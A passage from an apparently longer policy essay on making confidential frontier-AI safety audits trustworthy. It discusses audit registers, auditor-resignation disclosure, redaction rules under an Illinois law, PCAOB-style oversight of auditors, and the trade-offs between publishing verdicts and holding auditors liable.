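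A public register of audits would do more to make confidential verdicts trustworthy. Before starting work, the auditor would enter its name, the claims it will examine, the systems they concern and the report's due date. Nobody could delete an entry, and each would end with a verdict or an explanation of why the work stopped. Apollo's published terms with OpenAI include some of this information, but they cover only one engagement, and publishing them required OpenAI's consent.

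The register would help most against developers that commission several audits and publish the best result. In the earlier example with three auditors, a pass selected this way was worth nothing to the manager. If she could see all three verdicts, she would use the agent only after three passes, and the three audits would be worth 5.43 units. Even with a register, the developer could still run private rehearsals with its own staff or pay consultants to find the audit scope that suits it best.

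When a listed American company's financial auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce it within four business days. The company must also describe any significant disagreements with the auditor from the previous two years, and the auditor must write a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. An equivalent rule for AI developers would tell outsiders when a safety auditor left and whether the two had significant disagreements. Illinois has not adopted such a rule, so a developer could replace an auditor that was about to fail it, and outsiders might see only the second auditor's report.

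The penalty for breaking the rules matters too. A developer that withholds its audit report faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest companies that must be audited, those with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Some developers might prefer the fine to the publicity, but readers who knew the deadline would be alarmed if a developer missed it.

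Outsiders also need to know the standard behind a verdict, because if a government approves a model under a secret standard, they can't tell how hard that standard was to meet. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump in September to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that supports his executive order of 2 June.

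### Who decides what to remove?

In Illinois, the developer may redact the audit report only as necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for at least five years.

Regulators may find this hard to enforce, because the Act requires developers to send them the redacted report. Law firms describe the duty differently. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the developer publishes a redacted version and gives regulators "the audit report". McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says regulators receive the redacted version, which matches the wording of the Act. But the Act also exempts any unredacted audit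 report that regulators hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected that regulators might obtain one. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, the developer sends its own risk report to the EU's AI Office without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

Redactions would be easier to interpret if a neutral person read the full report and decided on each cut. American judges do something similar when they read disputed documents in private before ruling whether a party may withhold them. When the developer made the cuts, a missing passage lowered the manager's credence that the monitoring is sound from 0.70 to 0.61. If a neutral redactor would remove the passage in 70% of cases where the monitoring is sound and 75% of cases where it is unsound, her credence falls only to 0.69.

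Neutral redaction puts sound developers at a disadvantage. If the neutral redactor leaves the passage in, the manager's credence rises only to 0.74, compared with 0.90 when the developer chose to publish it, because the developer no longer deserves credit for openness. She would have to rely on the passage itself, which she should focus on anyway.

Recording the reason for each redaction takes less work than using a neutral redactor, and the recorded reasons become more useful with time. If a developer removes a paragraph because it describes a security hole, that reason no longer applies once someone fixes the hole. A rule could give every redaction a review date, after which the developer must publish the text or justify the redaction again. Outsiders would gradually learn whether the developer had been hiding exploits or bad news, which would help them interpret its next report.

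### How the United States supervises financial auditors

Financial auditors in the United States keep their working papers private, but the PCAOB, whose inspection findings gave a rough false-pass rate earlier, reads some of them. Congress created the PCAOB as a nonprofit corporation through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The SEC appoints its members and must approve its standards. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for most of its work, so it doesn't depend on contracts from the firms it inspects.

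Accounting firms must register with the PCAOB before they can audit listed companies. Each year it inspects the firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects the others at least every three years. Inspectors choose a sample of audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The PCAOB then publishes a report on each firm, describing the deficient audits without naming the clients. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

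The Act also makes a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers whose accounts are under review, responsible for choosing, paying and overseeing the auditor. The auditor can't sell the client certain consulting services, the partner in charge must hand the audit over to another partner after five years, and the firm must keep its working papers for seven years. Companies still pay the firms that audit them, and the deficiency rates show that many audits remain poor despite these safeguards.

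Inspection also depends on auditors not knowing in advance which audits will be checked. In 2019 KPMG's US firm agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because some of its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised old working papers before the inspectors arrived.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's register falls well short of this, since AB 1405 lets the state investigate reports of misconduct but does not require routine inspections. The state's designation scheme under SB 813 will include procedures for suspending auditors, who must also report each year on their methods and funding, but nobody has to re-examine a sample of their verdicts.

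### What can outsiders infer from a year without criticism?

Sarbanes-Oxley bars the PCAOB from publishing its criticisms of a firm's quality control, such as how the firm trains or supervises its auditors, for twelve months after the inspection report. If the firm corrects a problem to the PCAOB's satisfaction in that time, the criticism stays secret. Otherwise, it may become public. The rule is meant to give firms a strong reason to fix problems, and firms that can avoid publicity may also argue less with the inspectors.

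What an outsider can infer from a lack of published criticism depends on whether she cares about a firm's quality controls at the time of inspection or a year later. Suppose the PCAOB finds serious weaknesses in the controls of 50 of the 100 firms it inspects. Forty correct them to its satisfaction within the year, and it publishes its criticisms of the other ten. Of the 90 firms with no published criticism, 40 had a serious weakness when they were inspected.

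| | Before the year is up | After a year with no published criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the firm had a serious weakness when inspected | 50% | 44% |
| Chance that it still has one, if a quarter of the accepted corrections don't work | 50% or less, depending on progress | 11% |

Silence is therefore fairly good evidence about the firm's present controls, and it should reassure an investor deciding whether to trust the firm's next audit. An investor who relied on an audit the firm signed before the inspection learns almost nothing from it, because the firm may have done that work badly and improved since.

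The wait can be much longer than a year. In October 2011, the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls that dated from inspections in 2007. The PCAOB had never before published such criticisms of one of the four largest audit firms. Investors had gone about four years without a warning the PCAOB could have given them.

That delay would be harder to accept for AI, where a developer may have replaced the audited model several times before the criticism appeared. A version for AI auditors could publish at once that a serious criticism exists and which kinds of audit it affects, then release the details if the auditor hasn't corrected the problem within, say, three months. Auditors would lose some privacy, but readers would know which verdicts to distrust while the auditor fixes the problem.

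### Would stricter rules backfire?

If developers must publish every verdict, they may tell auditors less. Engineers who expect their remarks to appear in a published failing verdict will choose their words carefully, and lawyers may interpret "reasonably necessary" as narrowly as they can. METR learned a good deal at Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies cooperated beyond what any law required.

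This drawback could outweigh the benefit for some readers. Suppose compulsory publication makes staff so guarded that the false-pass rate rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The value of an audit to the manager then falls from 3.05 units to 1.25. But the clinic that already uses the agent, and would have kept using it if a fail had stayed secret, can now stop when the agent fails, which is worth 0.85 units to the clinic on average. Compulsory publication then does more good than harm only if users like the clinic outnumber hospitals like the manager's by more than about two to one.

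Legislators can reduce the conflict between disclosure and candour by requiring the developer to publish the audit's conclusion, its scope and the reasons for redactions, but not the remarks of individual engineers. Staff would then have less to fear from speaking candidly. Giving auditors a legal right of access, with penalties for misleading them, would also help. Illinois's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public statements, so it may already cover what a developer tells its auditor, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

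Liability has a different drawback, because an auditor that could lose a lawsuit over a mistaken pass may also fail sound systems or hedge its verdict until it means little. Suppose liability cuts the false-pass rate from 40% to 20%, but the auditor now passes only 75% of true claims instead of 95%. The audit becomes slightly more valuable to the manager, at 3.45 units. If the auditor passes only 60% of true claims, the value falls to 2.40, less than the lenient auditor's audit was worth. The two audits are equally valuable to her when the liable auditor passes about 69% of true claims.

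Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established best practice. This would let auditors state clear conclusions without fear of being held liable for honest mistakes. The protection depends on someone first defining best practice, and if that standard is weak, it would also protect auditors who do poor work.

Legislators also have to decide how an audit affects the developer's liability. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an early version of the bill under which courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model before the harm occurred, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have led more developers to seek certification, but it would also have given them a reason to pay for a pass even if no customer believed it. In the final law, an audit that follows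 the state's standards is relevant in court but not conclusive, so lawyers can argue about how demanding it was.

The last worry is that licensing will protect a few established firms. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, told legislators considering AB 1405 that the field lacked objective standards and that a register without them "will breed distrust", Citizen Portal reported. BSA, which represents software companies, called the state's plan for verification organisations premature. Both groups speak for companies that might have to pay for audits, but they are right that standards are missing. Customers may mistake a registration number for approval if they don't know that the state disclaims any endorsement.

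AB 1405 also gives licensed accountants an easier route by treating them as meeting several of its requirements if they follow their own profession's rules, which are much older than frontier AI. A large accounting firm could therefore enter the market with less new paperwork than a small group of machine learning researchers, who may be better at finding a flaw in a monitoring system. The Illinois audit duty could have a similar effect if few firms are ready. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the 2028 start left about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits need.

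Auditors are also harder to punish when there are few of them. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four accounting firms were large enough to audit most of the biggest companies, and a regulator that banned one of them would have left many clients with almost no choice. But a market with no entry requirements gives a developer a wider choice of lenient auditors. One answer is to license auditors for particular tasks, so that a small team could qualify to test monitoring systems without auditing a whole company. Publishing how well each auditor finds planted faults would also let newcomers prove their ability.
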